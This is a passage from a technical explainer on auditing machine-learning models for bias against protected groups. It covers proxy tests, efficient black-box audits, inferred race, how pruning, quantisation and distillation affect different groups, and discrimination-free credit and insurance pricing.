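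As a precaution, the auditor can restrict the test to people who have plausible counterparts in the other group. To find them, the auditor can train a model to predict group from the other inputs and keep only people with at least a 10% predicted chance of belonging to each group. In this example, that leaves about 29% of applicants. The result is more trustworthy for them but may not hold for the other 71%. If the result changes a lot when the auditor adds the excluded people back, the network's behaviour on unrealistic inputs may be responsible.

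Comparing real people from different groups who are nearly identical in other respects avoids made-up inputs, but it takes a lot of data and covers only the same range of people.

### Removing an attribute's indirect influence

Adler and colleagues developed a test for proxies that doesn't require retraining the network. It changes the other inputs just enough that none of them reveals the protected attribute on its own, and then reruns the network on the altered data.

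For a numerical input such as income, the procedure finds each person's rank within their own group. With two groups, it then replaces the person's income with the midpoint of the two groups' incomes at that rank. If the 75th percentile is $60,000 in one group and $40,000 in the other, the procedure assigns $50,000 to people at that rank in both groups. People keep their order within each group, so income remains useful for predicting repayment, but its distribution is the same in both groups. For a categorical input, the procedure changes as few people's categories as possible to give both groups the same proportions in each category.

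For the lender that approves everyone in type A postcodes, the procedure moves 100 members of group 1 from type A to type B and 100 members of group 0 from type B to type A, so that 60% of each group lives in type A. The lender's model then changes its decision for these 200 of the 1,000 applicants, and the 40-point gap disappears.

Adler and colleagues measured influence by how far the model's accuracy fell. This gave erratic results for models that were inaccurate to begin with, so they also measured how often a model's new predictions matched its old ones. The second measure suits an audit better because it also counts changes to the model's mistakes.

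On the Adult data, they used a decision tree that predicted income to compare their test with one by Henelius and colleagues, which scrambles an input directly. Scrambling race or sex changed almost none of the tree's predictions. Their own test removed the traces of race from the other inputs, which changed 8% of the predictions. Removing the traces of sex changed 13%.

They also checked how well a student's structure agreed with the indirect test. They fitted large decision trees to the predictions of other models and ranked inputs by how often each appeared on the path to a prediction. Across three datasets, the correlation between this ranking and the one from the indirect test was 0.41 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.66). Disagreements are expected because a tree may use one of several interchangeable inputs and ignore the rest. In an artificial dataset, for example, three inputs carried identical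 information and a tree used only the first. Direct scrambling found no influence for the other two, while the indirect test gave all three almost the same influence.

The test treats inputs one at a time, so it can miss proxies that exist only in combination. Suppose two yes-or-no answers always match in one group and always differ in the other, and each answer is "yes" half the time in both groups. The procedure would leave both answers unchanged, although together they identify everyone's group. The altered data can also contain unrealistic people, such as a surgeon with a cleaner's income. And a large influence doesn't show that the network uses the input as a proxy for race, since the same information may have a legitimate use.

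Queries can't answer some questions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) discusses the objections that an auditor without internal access can't study a system's components separately or suggest how to fix them, and that overly simple tests may mislead. An auditor with the weights could look for an internal feature that combines the two answers and check, as described earlier, whether the network uses it.

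### Audits with few queries

These tests may take thousands of queries, which a company may charge for or limit. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number by choosing each batch of cases based on the earlier results. Its method, BAFA, trains small language models, called surrogates, to imitate the audited model's scores. It looks for two surrogates that fit all the scores collected so far, one with the largest possible gap between groups and one with the smallest. It then queries the audited model on the cases where the two surrogates disagree most, and repeats this until their gaps are close together.

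BAFA was tested on a deliberately biased hate speech detector and on GPT-4.1-mini predicting people's professions from biographies. In both tests, it estimated the gap between groups in how reliably the model ranked positive cases above negative ones. For the hate speech detector, BAFA's average error fell below 0.02 after 144 queries, compared with 5,956 for random sampling balanced across groups. For the biographies, BAFA needed 340 queries and random sampling needed 1,748. BAFA's advantage was smaller when an error of 0.05 was acceptable, and a simpler search method then needed fewer queries than BAFA on the biographies.

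The surrogates imitated the audited model's scores reliably only after roughly 500 to 750 queries. BAFA had therefore measured the gap long before it had a faithful copy of the model, which fits Blattner and colleagues' argument that an explanation of a gap needn't explain the whole score. Before the copy is faithful, an auditor shouldn't use the surrogates' structure to find out which inputs matter.

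The query counts are somewhat too low for real use, because Hartmann and colleagues knew the true gap and could see when the error became small. An auditor has to rely on the distance between the two surrogates' gaps, and the range between them is guaranteed to contain the true gap only if some surrogate can match the audited model.

A company may also object that an auditor who builds a good copy of its model has in effect stolen it. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, propose learning only how the model treats people in one group compared with people in another. These comparisons are enough to estimate the largest gap between any two groups and to show which applicants it is widest among, but not to identify the model, since several different models would fit the same answers. If the owner alters some answers to hide a gap, the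 method still works as long as the chance of a false comparison stays below one half. Above that, when the comparisons are yes-or-no, the owner could make the opposite pattern look true.

### When the network changes after the audit

When a lender retrains its model, an audit of the old network doesn't automatically apply to the new one. One earlier approach required the new model to give the same answers on the cases used in the audit. Ajarra and Basu point out in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) that when the audit cases are numerous enough to reconstruct the model, this rule prevents almost any meaningful update.

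They propose that the owner tell the auditor which class of models the owner may switch to. The auditor uses the old model's answers to estimate that model's demographic parity difference, then looks for models in the new class with the same difference. In a weak audit, the auditor needs to find only one such model, while in a strong audit the auditor must identify all of them so that the owner can choose freely among them. They prove that both kinds of audit are possible for any finite class.

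An update to the network can change the source of a gap without changing its size. A lender could replace a model that approves by postcode with one that approves at random, at a different rate for each group, and still have a gap of 40 points. The auditor should therefore repeat the direct and indirect tests after an update, and fit a new student if the old one no longer matches the network in every group.

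### When the auditor has to guess people's race

All of these comparisons depend on knowing who belongs to which group. US lenders generally may not collect race for loans other than mortgages, so auditors often infer it. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines a person's surname with the area where they live. It gives each racial group *k* a weight, then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1:

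$$w_k=P(k\mid\text{surname})\times P(\text{area}\mid k),\qquad \text{probability of group }k=\frac{w_k}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Suppose that 30% of people with a certain surname are Black and 70% are white, and that a Black person is four times as likely as a white person to live in a certain area. Someone with that surname who lives in that area then has a (4 × 0.3)/(4 × 0.3 + 0.7), or 63%, chance of being Black.

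*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) shows that when an auditor uses inferred race in a regression as if it were real race, each labelled group's coefficient is a weighted average of the true effects for the real groups mixed within it. Suppose 80% of the people labelled as a minority belong to that minority, and so do 5% of the people labelled as the majority. A true gap of 10 points then appears as 10 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 7.5 points. If the minority label applies to 10% of people, 93.5% of all labels are correct, yet the regression misses a quarter of the gap.

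This calculation assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to the network's decisions. When both depend on where people live, the measured gap can also be too large. Suppose an auditor infers group from postcode alone, labelling everyone in type A postcodes as group 1. The lender that approves by postcode then appears to approve 100% of group 1 and none of group 0, a gap of 100 points. The lender that runs a lottery by group appears to approve 67% of group 1 and 50% of group 0, a gap of 17 points. The true gap is 40 points for both lenders.

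Xin and colleagues found distortions in both directions when they linked self-reported race from North Carolina voter records to car insurance premiums by ZIP code. The labelling errors varied with an area's racial composition and economic conditions, and remained correlated with premiums after they controlled for other factors. In an audit of a student, wrong labels distort both its coefficient on race and the group-by-group fidelity figures used to check that coefficient. Xin and colleagues cite work by Kallus and others showing that an auditor using inferred race can generally determine only a range for the gap, not a single value. An auditor who can get self-reported race for even a sample of applicants can use it to estimate how often the labels are wrong and whether the errors are related to the network's decisions.

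## Does compression change whom a network fails?

Developers often compress a network after testing it, so that it runs faster or fits on a phone. They may prune it, distil it or store its weights with fewer digits (quantisation). The result is a different model, and it can make mistakes about different people even if its overall accuracy hardly changes. Suppose a network scores 900 majority applicants and 100 minority applicants. Pruning corrects 15 of its mistakes about the majority and adds 10 mistakes about the minority. Overall accuracy rises by half a percentage point, but accuracy for the minority falls by 10 percentage points.

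An audit of the full network doesn't cover a compressed version that a lender deploys later, just as it doesn't cover any other update. If an auditor compresses a network to make it readable, and the compression affects some groups more than others, the readable version gives a false picture of the original. Most research on compression's uneven effects counts mistakes in each group instead of comparing rates of favourable decisions, and it deals with images, speech and text rather than credit.

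### Pruned image classifiers

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each level of pruning to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. For each category, they tested whether pruning changed accuracy by a different amount than it changed accuracy overall.

| Weights removed | Overall accuracy | Categories with a significantly different change |
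|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 |

About 50 of the 1,000 categories would differ by chance at the significance level used, so the figure for 30% pruning means little. At 50% pruning, 170 categories differed, although overall accuracy had fallen by less than a percentage point. The categories that did worse than average lost more than the others gained. Quantising the weights to eight bits had a smaller effect, with 119 or 144 categories differing, depending on the method.

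Hooker and colleagues then looked at the images for which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of the unpruned networks. When 90% of the weights were removed, these made up about a tenth of the test images. They were hard even for an unpruned network, which classified only 39.8% of them correctly, compared with 76.8% of all images. When 85 people examined a sample, they judged that 20% of these images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of other images. So some of the lost accuracy was on images with no clear right answer.

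A second paper, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020), examined protected attributes using networks trained to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Removing 95% of the weights reduced overall accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%. The paper reports relative changes in each group's error rates, which the table converts to approximate error rates after pruning.

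| Type of error | Men, before | Men, after | Women, before | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls other hair blond | 0.9% | 1.4% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| Misses blond hair | 62.7% | 67.9% | 19.1% | 26.8% |
| All errors | 2.4% | 3.0% | 7.2% | 8.9% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasise that compression made the networks wrongly call hair blond 50% more often for men and only 6% more often for women. They link this to the training data, where blond men made up 0.85% of the images and blond women 14%, and conclude that compression amplifies bias against under-represented groups. But the rise for men was only half a percentage point, and the networks also missed blond hair 40% more often in women, against 8% more often in men. The gap between the sexes narrowed slightly for each of these two errors but widened for all errors together, so the conclusion depends heavily on which error an auditor chooses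 and whether the comparison is relative or absolute.

Later results on the same photographs were less worrying. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) examined sex, age, body weight and skin tone in networks pruned gradually during training by removing their smallest weights. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar, 2026) summarises its results as showing that moderate pruning need not increase bias, but that disparities appear for some attributes when few weights remain.

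### Why some groups are more sensitive

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, offer a mathematical explanation. Let *R*(*a*) be the increase in group *a*'s average loss when pruning changes the network's weights from θ to θ̄. Loss is the measure of error that training minimises. They prove that

$$R(a)\le \|g_a\|\,\|\bar\theta-\theta\|+\tfrac12\,\lambda(H_a)\,\|\bar\theta-\theta\|^2+O\big(\|\bar\theta-\theta\|^3\big).$$

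The distance ‖θ̄ − θ‖ measures how far pruning moves the weights, and it is the same for every group. The gradient *g*ₐ measures how steeply the group's loss changes as the weights begin to move. The Hessian *H*ₐ describes how that gradient changes, and its largest eigenvalue, λ(*H*ₐ), is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends upwards most sharply. The last term is negligible when the weights move only a little.

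Suppose pruning moves the weights by 0.1. For a majority group with a gradient of size 0.1 and a curvature of 2, the gradient and curvature terms add up to 0.1 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 0.02. For a minority group with a gradient of size 0.9 and a curvature of 10, they add up to 0.9 × 0.1 + ½ × 10 × 0.1² = 0.14, so the minority's loss could rise seven times as much.

Small groups tend to have large gradients because training stops when the average gradient over all cases is close to zero, which can happen when the groups' own gradients cancel out. If 90% of cases come from the majority, the minority's gradient must be nine times as long as the majority's, and point the opposite way, for the two to cancel. Curvature depends partly on how close a group's predictions are to the decision boundary. Tran and colleagues' upper bound on curvature includes the term *f*(1 − *f*), where *f* is the predicted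 probability. This term is 0.25 for an applicant with a predicted probability of 0.5, but only about 0.01 for one at 0.99. A group with many borderline applicants is therefore more exposed to harm from compression.

The inequality gives an upper bound on the harm but doesn't predict how much will occur. With two groups, the gradients that cancel out point in opposite directions. If pruning moves the weights in a direction that raises the majority's loss, then to first order it lowers the minority's loss, by nine times as much in this example. A group with a large gradient is sensitive to pruning, but its loss may rise or fall.

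Tran and colleagues found that removing weights from a network can widen or narrow the gaps in accuracy between groups. In a network that classified faces by ethnicity, accuracy for white people, who made up 42% of the data, held steady or rose as they removed more weights, while accuracy for the smallest group, with 7% of the data, fell sharply. In a smaller network, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst age groups was 17.9 points with 30% of the weights removed, 18.6 points with 50%, and 13.4 points with 90%.

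### Speech recognition

Kolluri and colleagues studied a speech recogniser in which the Whisper encoder turns sound into internal features and a language model turns those features into text. They removed the encoder's top layers two at a time, retrained the part that connects it to the language model, and tested each version on 26,417 recordings from the Fair-Speech dataset, whose speakers reported their own ethnicity. The table shows word error rates, which are the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken.

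| Layers removed, of 32 | Everyone | Black speakers | Asian speakers | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 27.2% | 13.7% | 13.5 | 1.99 |
| 2 | 21.1% | 28.1% | 13.1% | 15.0 | 2.15 |
| 4 | 25.2% | 34.3% | 16.3% | 18.0 | 2.10 |
| 8 | 37.6% | 51.0% | 26.5% | 24.5 | 1.92 |

Removing two layers lowered the overall error rate but raised the rate for Black speakers, which was already the highest of any group. An engineer who checked only the overall rate would have approved the change.

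The evidence for this first step is weaker than it looks. Kolluri and colleagues give a *p*-value of 0.009 for the rise of 0.9 points, but a standard correction for the seven ethnic groups they tested would require a value below about 0.007. They also resampled recordings rather than speakers, although the dataset has only 593 speakers. And they trained each version only once, so retraining alone might account for part of the change. The much larger gap after eight layers is harder to explain by chance.

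Other comparisons gave mixed results. The gap between men and women grew from 3.3 to 11.1 points, with higher error rates for men. The gap between age groups narrowed because the oldest speakers, who had the highest error rate at the start, saw their error rate rise the least. On Common Voice, another collection of recordings, speakers with Indian and South Asian accents had 1.42 times the error rate of US speakers before pruning and 1.39 times after pruning removed eight layers. The difference between the two groups' error rates, however, grew from 4.7 to 7.0 points.

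Retraining more of the system did not remove the disparity. Kolluri and colleagues used LoRA, which adds a small number of trainable weights to the language model. For the unpruned system, this cut the overall error rate from 21.6% to 17.7%, but the ratio of Black speakers' error rate to Asian speakers' rose from 1.99 to 2.20 because the error rate fell proportionally more for Asian speakers.

In *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) removed individual weights from Whisper instead of whole layers, without retraining. They used Wanda, which scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical strength of its input signal. In the largest model, removing half the weights raised the error rate by 7.89 points for Black speakers and 0.43 points for Asian speakers, and left it almost unchanged for white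 speakers. If each error takes five seconds to correct, Black speakers would spend 64 seconds more than Asian speakers on corrections per minute of speech, up from 30.

The same pruning reduced the ratio between the highest and lowest group error rates by 56% in the smallest Whisper model but increased it by 58% in the largest. The three models with results between these two followed the order of model size. The ratio fell in the small models because pruning raised the best-served group's error rate proportionally more. Ginjala and colleagues suggest that in the large models Wanda removes weights used for rarer kinds of speech, but their experiments can't confirm this. Because the effect depends on model size, an auditor can't predict it for one network by testing a smaller version.

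Quantisation to eight bits was nearly harmless, with significant changes in only 7 of 427 comparisons. At four bits, some failures were severe. The smallest model produced runaway, repetitive transcripts for 20 of 66 recordings by speakers with a Kanuri accent (30.3%), up from 3 (4.5%).

The ratio between two groups' error rates can fall even when the gap between them does not. When Ginjala and colleagues quantised the second-smallest model to four bits, the error rate rose from 9.6% to 12.3% for Canadian accents and from 24.9% to 27.8% for African accents. The ratio fell from 2.6 to 2.3, but the gap grew slightly, from 15.3 to 15.5 percentage points.

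*Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey, also describes compression both reducing and increasing bias. In one study, removing whole rows of weights reduced bias in the internal features of speech models more consistently than other methods. In another, removing more than half the weights from a system that detects spoken keywords could sharply increase the gap between its performance for women and for men.

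### Language models

Pruning methods for language models often use a calibration set, a small collection of texts that helps estimate which weights matter. In *Less Is More?*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) tested whether a balanced calibration set would produce a fair model, using three language models with between 1.1 and 8 billion weights. The models summarised collections of political tweets or product reviews, and a summary counted as fair if it represented opinions in the same proportions as the source.

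Researchers built six kinds of calibration set, including one-sided, balanced and mixed ones, and combined them with several pruning methods. On four measures of fairness, the pruning method mattered more than the calibration set. Fairness generally declined as they removed more weights, up to a limit of 40%, but there were many exceptions.

Huang and colleagues pruned the largest model using only right-leaning tweets for calibration. At 40% pruning, the pruning method Wanda made summaries of political tweets less balanced by 0.128 on a scale from 0 (balanced) to 1 (completely one-sided), while their own method, HGLA, made them more balanced by 0.170. At 10% pruning, both methods made the summaries less balanced.

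People who compared pairs of summaries also rated HGLA highest. Its score implies that they would prefer its summaries to those of the lowest-rated method about 64% of the time. But Huang and colleagues chose a setting in which fairness had already improved, and they guaranteed only about 30 comparisons per method, so the test is weak evidence that HGLA is fairer in general. The calibration finding matters more for an audit, because a developer who says only that the calibration data was balanced gives little assurance about the pruned model.

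The summaries concern the balance of opinions rather than the treatment of people. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) tested protected attributes more directly. It used 12,148 ambiguous questions about age, gender, race, religion and social class, in which a model that names a person or group is guessing. It compared three unpruned language models with 36 pruned versions, made by three methods that removed between 10% and 70% of the weights, and reported that pruning amplified bias.

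### Students that differ from their teachers

Distillation also changes which cases a model gets wrong. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, compared teachers with smaller neural networks trained on both the teacher's outputs and the true labels. They varied the temperature *T*, a setting that softens the teacher's probabilities before the student learns from them. If *z*ᵢ is the teacher's raw score for category *i*, the softened probability is

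$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

With two categories and raw scores of 4 and 0, the teacher gives the first category a probability of 98% at temperature *T* = 1 and 73% at *T* = 4. A higher temperature gives the student more information about the categories that the teacher ranked lower.

On ImageNet, they trained five teachers and five students of each kind and tested each category much as Hooker and colleagues had. For one pair of network designs, 397 of the 1,000 categories differed significantly between teacher and student at a temperature of 2, and 206 did at a temperature of 5. The student's overall accuracy was only one or two points below the teacher's.

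Mohammadshahi and Ioannou also measured the demographic parity difference and the gap in equalised odds on three other datasets, including celebrity photographs and hate speech. Both gaps generally shrank as the temperature rose, except at extreme temperatures of 20 or more, and the student's gaps were sometimes smaller than the teacher's. Smaller gaps are good for a company that plans to deploy the student, but an auditor who relied on such a student would underestimate the teacher's disparity.

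In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, distilled networks (students) generally agreed with the networks they were trained to imitate (teachers) on ordinary test data. They often diverged on difficult data, which for images meant the subgroup with the worst results, so high agreement on ordinary cases doesn't rule out disagreement on such a subgroup. Compared with networks of the same size trained without a teacher, the students did better on ordinary data and about the same on difficult data.

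Ginjala and colleagues reported a more favourable result for distilled versions of Whisper. The ratio between the highest and lowest group error rates was narrower for the student than for the teacher in 21 of 27 comparisons. It was clearly wider in four, mostly for one teacher-student pair on the ethnicity data. However, the student's overall error rate was higher in all 27 comparisons, by as much as 31%, and a narrower ratio benefits no group if it results only from a proportionally larger rise in the best-served group's error rate.

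### Limiting the extra harm to each group

Tran and colleagues propose training the network so that every group has the same average loss. In their experiment, doing this after removing 90% of the weights reduced the accuracy gap between age groups from 13.4 to 5.0 points, but overall accuracy fell from 55.9% to 47.2%.

Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Act*, object that equal losses take no account of how well the original network served each group. They limit the harm that pruning adds. If *A* is the network's overall accuracy and *A*ₐ its accuracy for group *a*, they require that

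$$\big(A_a^{\text{original}}-A_a^{\text{pruned}}\big)-\big(A^{\text{original}}-A^{\text{pruned}}\big)\le\varepsilon$$

for every group. Suppose overall accuracy falls from 90% to 88% and one group's accuracy falls from 80% to 75%. The group has lost 5 points, which is 3 more than the network as a whole, so the pruned network fails if the tolerance ε is 2 points.

The method enforces the limit by retraining the pruned network with a separate penalty for each group. A group's penalty grows while its excess loss of accuracy is above the tolerance and shrinks while that loss is below it. Because each small batch of training data may include few members of a minority, the method estimates accuracy from a running record of recent cases for each group.

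The table compares the method with ordinary retraining. Each figure is the excess accuracy loss, in percentage points, for the worst-affected group.

| Groups | Weights removed | Tolerance | Training data: ordinary | Training data: constrained | Test data: ordinary | Test data: constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, in the FairFace photographs | 99% | 2 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Race and gender combined, in the UTKFace photographs | 92.5% | 3 | 30.7 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
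| 100 categories of object, in the CIFAR-100 images | 92.5% | 2 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 13.8 |

The constrained networks always met the tolerance on the training data. On test data, they were barely better than the ordinary networks, and two of the three exceeded the tolerance. Hashemizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that none of the methods they tried, including their own, reliably prevents unequal harm on unseen data.

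The gap between the constrained network's training and test accuracy helps explain the CIFAR-100 result. The network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 64.8% of the test images. With almost no mistakes on the training data, it could satisfy the constraint without learning to treat the categories equally on new images. Chance also inflates the test figure for the worst category, because each category has only 100 test images. If pruning changes whether the network is right on a quarter of them, with gains and losses equally likely, the standard error of each category's change in accuracy is about 5 points, and the worst of 100 categories would appear to lose about 12 points by chance alone.

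A developer could try to enforce the limit on cases the network has not trained on, but would then need more cases to check the result. The constraint also preserves any existing disparity. If the original network is 90% accurate for one group and 70% for another, a pruned network with 88% and 68% satisfies the constraint perfectly.

### What to measure again

An auditor should test the exact compressed version that the company will use, including any retraining and quantisation. In Ginjala and colleagues' tests, ranking models by the ratio between their worst and best groups gave almost the same order before and after compression, but the size of the disparities changed. They recommend that audits include at least one pruned version and one with fewer than eight bits per weight.

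The most efficient comparison runs both networks on the same new cases. Suppose that, among *n* members of a group, the compressed network is newly wrong about *b* people and newly right about *c*. The change in the group's error rate and its approximate 95% confidence interval are

$$\frac{b-c}{n}\ \pm\ 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}.$$

If compression causes 30 new mistakes and 15 corrections among 500 people, the error rate rises by 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 5.6. With an error rate of about 20%, testing each network on a separate sample of 500 would make the interval about twice as wide, and it would include zero. The interval doesn't include the variation between training runs, so if the developer retrained the network after pruning it, the auditor should ask for several retrained versions.

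Pruning can lower a group's loan approval rate without changing its error rate. If a pruned network newly refuses ten of 100 minority applicants, five who would have repaid and five who would have defaulted, it makes five new mistakes and corrects five old ones. The group's error rate stays the same, but its approval rate falls by 10 percentage points. After pruning, an auditor therefore has to measure the demographic parity difference again, along with the error rates for people who would repay and people who would default. The auditor also has to report each gap both in percentage points and as a ratio, because the two can move in opposite directions.

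The auditor should also repeat the tests for direct dependence and proxies, as after any update. When group labels are missing, an auditor can start with the people whose results changed. Hooker and colleagues found that the photographs on which pruned and unpruned networks disagreed disproportionately showed under-represented attributes, and they suggest giving such cases to human reviewers. For a lender, these cases would be the applicants whom one version approves and the other refuses.

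## Can the sparse model be used to reduce the dependence?

A lender that finds its network depends on a protected attribute can deploy a readable model instead, take the attribute's effect out of the formula, fit a student model under a fairness constraint, or remove the units or internal features responsible. Some of these changes reduce direct dependence but leave the gap between groups, while others close the gap by making the decision depend more directly on the attribute.

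### Replacing the network

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions from the start, instead of building a second model to explain a network. Unless the second model copies the network perfectly, it is wrong about some people and nobody can be sure which, and if it did copy the network perfectly, nobody would need the network.

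Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for tables whose columns have natural meanings. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms Rudin's team tried differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable results helped the team find and correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions much more. Rudin's other example is COMPAS, which is no more accurate than the three-rule list for Broward County described earlier.

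Rudin proposes a ban on black-box models for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require companies to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. Rudin also names two obstacles: a company can't easily charge for each use of a three-line rule, and readable models take more computation and expertise to build.

Most later comparisons support Rudin's view of tabular data. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven GAMs with seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. Two other papers score models by how often they rank a random person who has the outcome above a random person who doesn't. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports 84.3% for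 an EBM, the dense kind of GAM discussed earlier, and 84.4% for the best black-box model. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports averages across 24 real datasets of 90.8% for an EBM and 90.9% for the best set of boosted trees. Two readable models more compact than the EBM trailed by 0.6 to 1.4 points on average.

The competition has since become stronger. A tabular foundation model is a network pretrained on a huge number of tables, many of them synthetic. It predicts new cases from a table of past ones without changing its weights. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that one such model beat every other single model on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that that model's successor beat AutoGluon, which combines many models, in 79% of tests on the same benchmark.

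*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) rates models by how often they beat each other. The best EBM was rated 1292 and the leading model 1569, which implies that the leading model would beat the EBM about 83% of the time. The ratings don't measure the margin of each win, and the small differences in the earlier comparisons suggest that many of the wins are narrow.

The simplest models do less well in credit scoring. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) varied the share of borrowers who default in six datasets. When 15% defaulted, TabPFN-3 rated a random defaulter as riskier than a random payer 78.3% of the time, compared with 77.0% for boosted trees and 71.6% for logistic regression. When only 0.25% defaulted, TabPFN-3 did so 71.8% of the time, and logistic regression, at 68.9%, was slightly ahead of boosted trees,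 at 68.3%. TabPFN-3 also predicted too few defaults in all 14 of the paper's default datasets, by an average of 1.4 percentage points, while logistic regression's predicted default rate was almost exactly right on average.

A GAM might recover much of what logistic regression loses, but a lender has to try several readable models to find the best one for yes-or-no outcomes. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for such problems.

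A model of a type considered readable may still be hard to interpret. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that accurate GAMs with terms for pairs of inputs often have contour plots too irregular for practitioners to check against what they know. Koike restricts each pair's contribution to a single smooth bump. The resulting models are about as accurate as ordinary GAMs and nearly as accurate as GAMs with unrestricted pair terms.

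The case for replacement is weaker for images and text. Rudin accepts that deep networks have a large advantage with images, but argues that designers can make them partly readable without losing accuracy. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) makes the same claim even for the hardest image benchmarks. But these models are still deep networks, and a person can follow only part of their computation. The toxicity classifier with a sparse final layer had the same limitation.

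The more basic objection is that a readable model can depend on a protected attribute just as much as a network does. For example, the Broward County rule list uses sex directly, and the age-only model described earlier was about as unfair as COMPAS. Rudin and colleagues don't claim otherwise, but they argue that people can debate the fairness of a transparent model more easily, and that letting defendants check the calculation is itself a kind of procedural fairness.

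A lender that deploys a distilled student also keeps the network's dependence on protected attributes. A lender that wants a replacement should therefore consider fitting a readable model to real outcomes, then measure its gaps from scratch.

### Taking the attribute out of the formula

Suppose an auditor has established that a network's score is *Z* + 0.3*A*, as in the earlier example, where the postcode score *Z* and group *A* have a correlation of 0.8. If the auditor tries to remove the dependence by deleting *A* and refitting the model, the result is 1.24*Z*, because the coefficient on *Z* now includes part of *A*'s effect.

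The alternative is to leave the coefficient on postcode unchanged and hold group at its average of 0. The score is then *Z*.

| Model | Score | Covariance with group | Gap between group averages | Variance of original scores explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | *Z* + 0.3*A* | 1.10 | 2.20 | 100% |
| Delete group and refit | 1.24*Z* | 0.99 | 1.98 | 97.9% |
| Hold group at its average | *Z* | 0.80 | 1.60 | 94.3% |

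Neither repaired model uses group as an input, so neither depends on it directly. But the refitted model gives postcode 24% more weight than it had when group was available. For someone in group −1 whose postcode score is 0.8, the average for group 1, the original score is 0.5, the averaged model gives 0.8, and the refitted model gives 0.99. The refitted model scores this person partly as a member of group 1 because of where they live. The averaged model doesn't, which is why it fits the original scores less well. It still has a gap of 1.6 points between the groups, because they live in different places.

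Insurers face the same choice, since EU law forbids them to use sex in setting prices. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices*, start from the best estimate of a customer's claims, μ(*x*, *a*), which uses both the ordinary inputs *x* and the protected attribute *a*. If the insurer drops the attribute and refits, the price becomes

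$$\mu(x)=\sum_a \mu(x,a)\,P(a\mid x).$$

The weights *P*(*a* | *x*) are the chances that a customer with those inputs belongs to each group. The model never calculates them explicitly, but its best predictions are the same as if it had guessed the customer's sex from the other inputs. Lindholm and colleagues replace these weights with ones that are the same for every customer:

$$\mu^*(x)=\sum_a \mu(x,a)\,P^*(a).$$

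The usual choice for *P*\* is each group's share of all customers. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) credits Lindholm and others with the first mathematical definitions of direct and indirect discrimination in this field.

To see the difference, suppose half of an insurer's customers are women and 40% work part-time. Women make up 80% of part-time workers and 30% of full-time workers. Women claim €100 a year less than men who work the same hours, and part-time workers claim €50 a year less than full-time workers of the same sex.

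| Price | Part-time woman | Part-time man | Full-time woman | Full-time man | Average for men minus average for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | €350 | €450 | €400 | €500 | €124 |
| Sex dropped, model refitted | €370 | €370 | €470 | €470 | €48 |
| Sex averaged out | €400 | €400 | €450 | €450 | €24 |

With sex dropped, the discount for part-time work is €100, although part-time work reduces claims by only €50. The other €50 is a discount for probably being a woman. Averaging brings the discount back to €50. Men still pay €24 more on average because fewer of them work part-time. All three sets of prices bring in the same total here, but they may not if the effect of sex varies with working hours. An insurer may then need different weights.

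A lender can apply the same formula to a whole network by running each applicant through the network once for every value of the attribute and taking a weighted average of the outputs. It should not input an average value of the attribute instead, because that can give a very different result. Suppose a fifth of applicants have *a* = 1 in the earlier example, where the network's output jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 as *a* goes from 0 to 1. Averaging the outputs gives 0.20, but an input of *a* = 0.2 gives 0.002.

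The method works only if the network received the attribute in training. If the lender left out group and the network learned 1.24*Z*, there is no group term to average. Someone would have to fit a model that includes group to real outcomes to discover that 0.24 of the coefficient is due to group. That requires data on the protected attribute, which a lender may not be allowed to collect or use.

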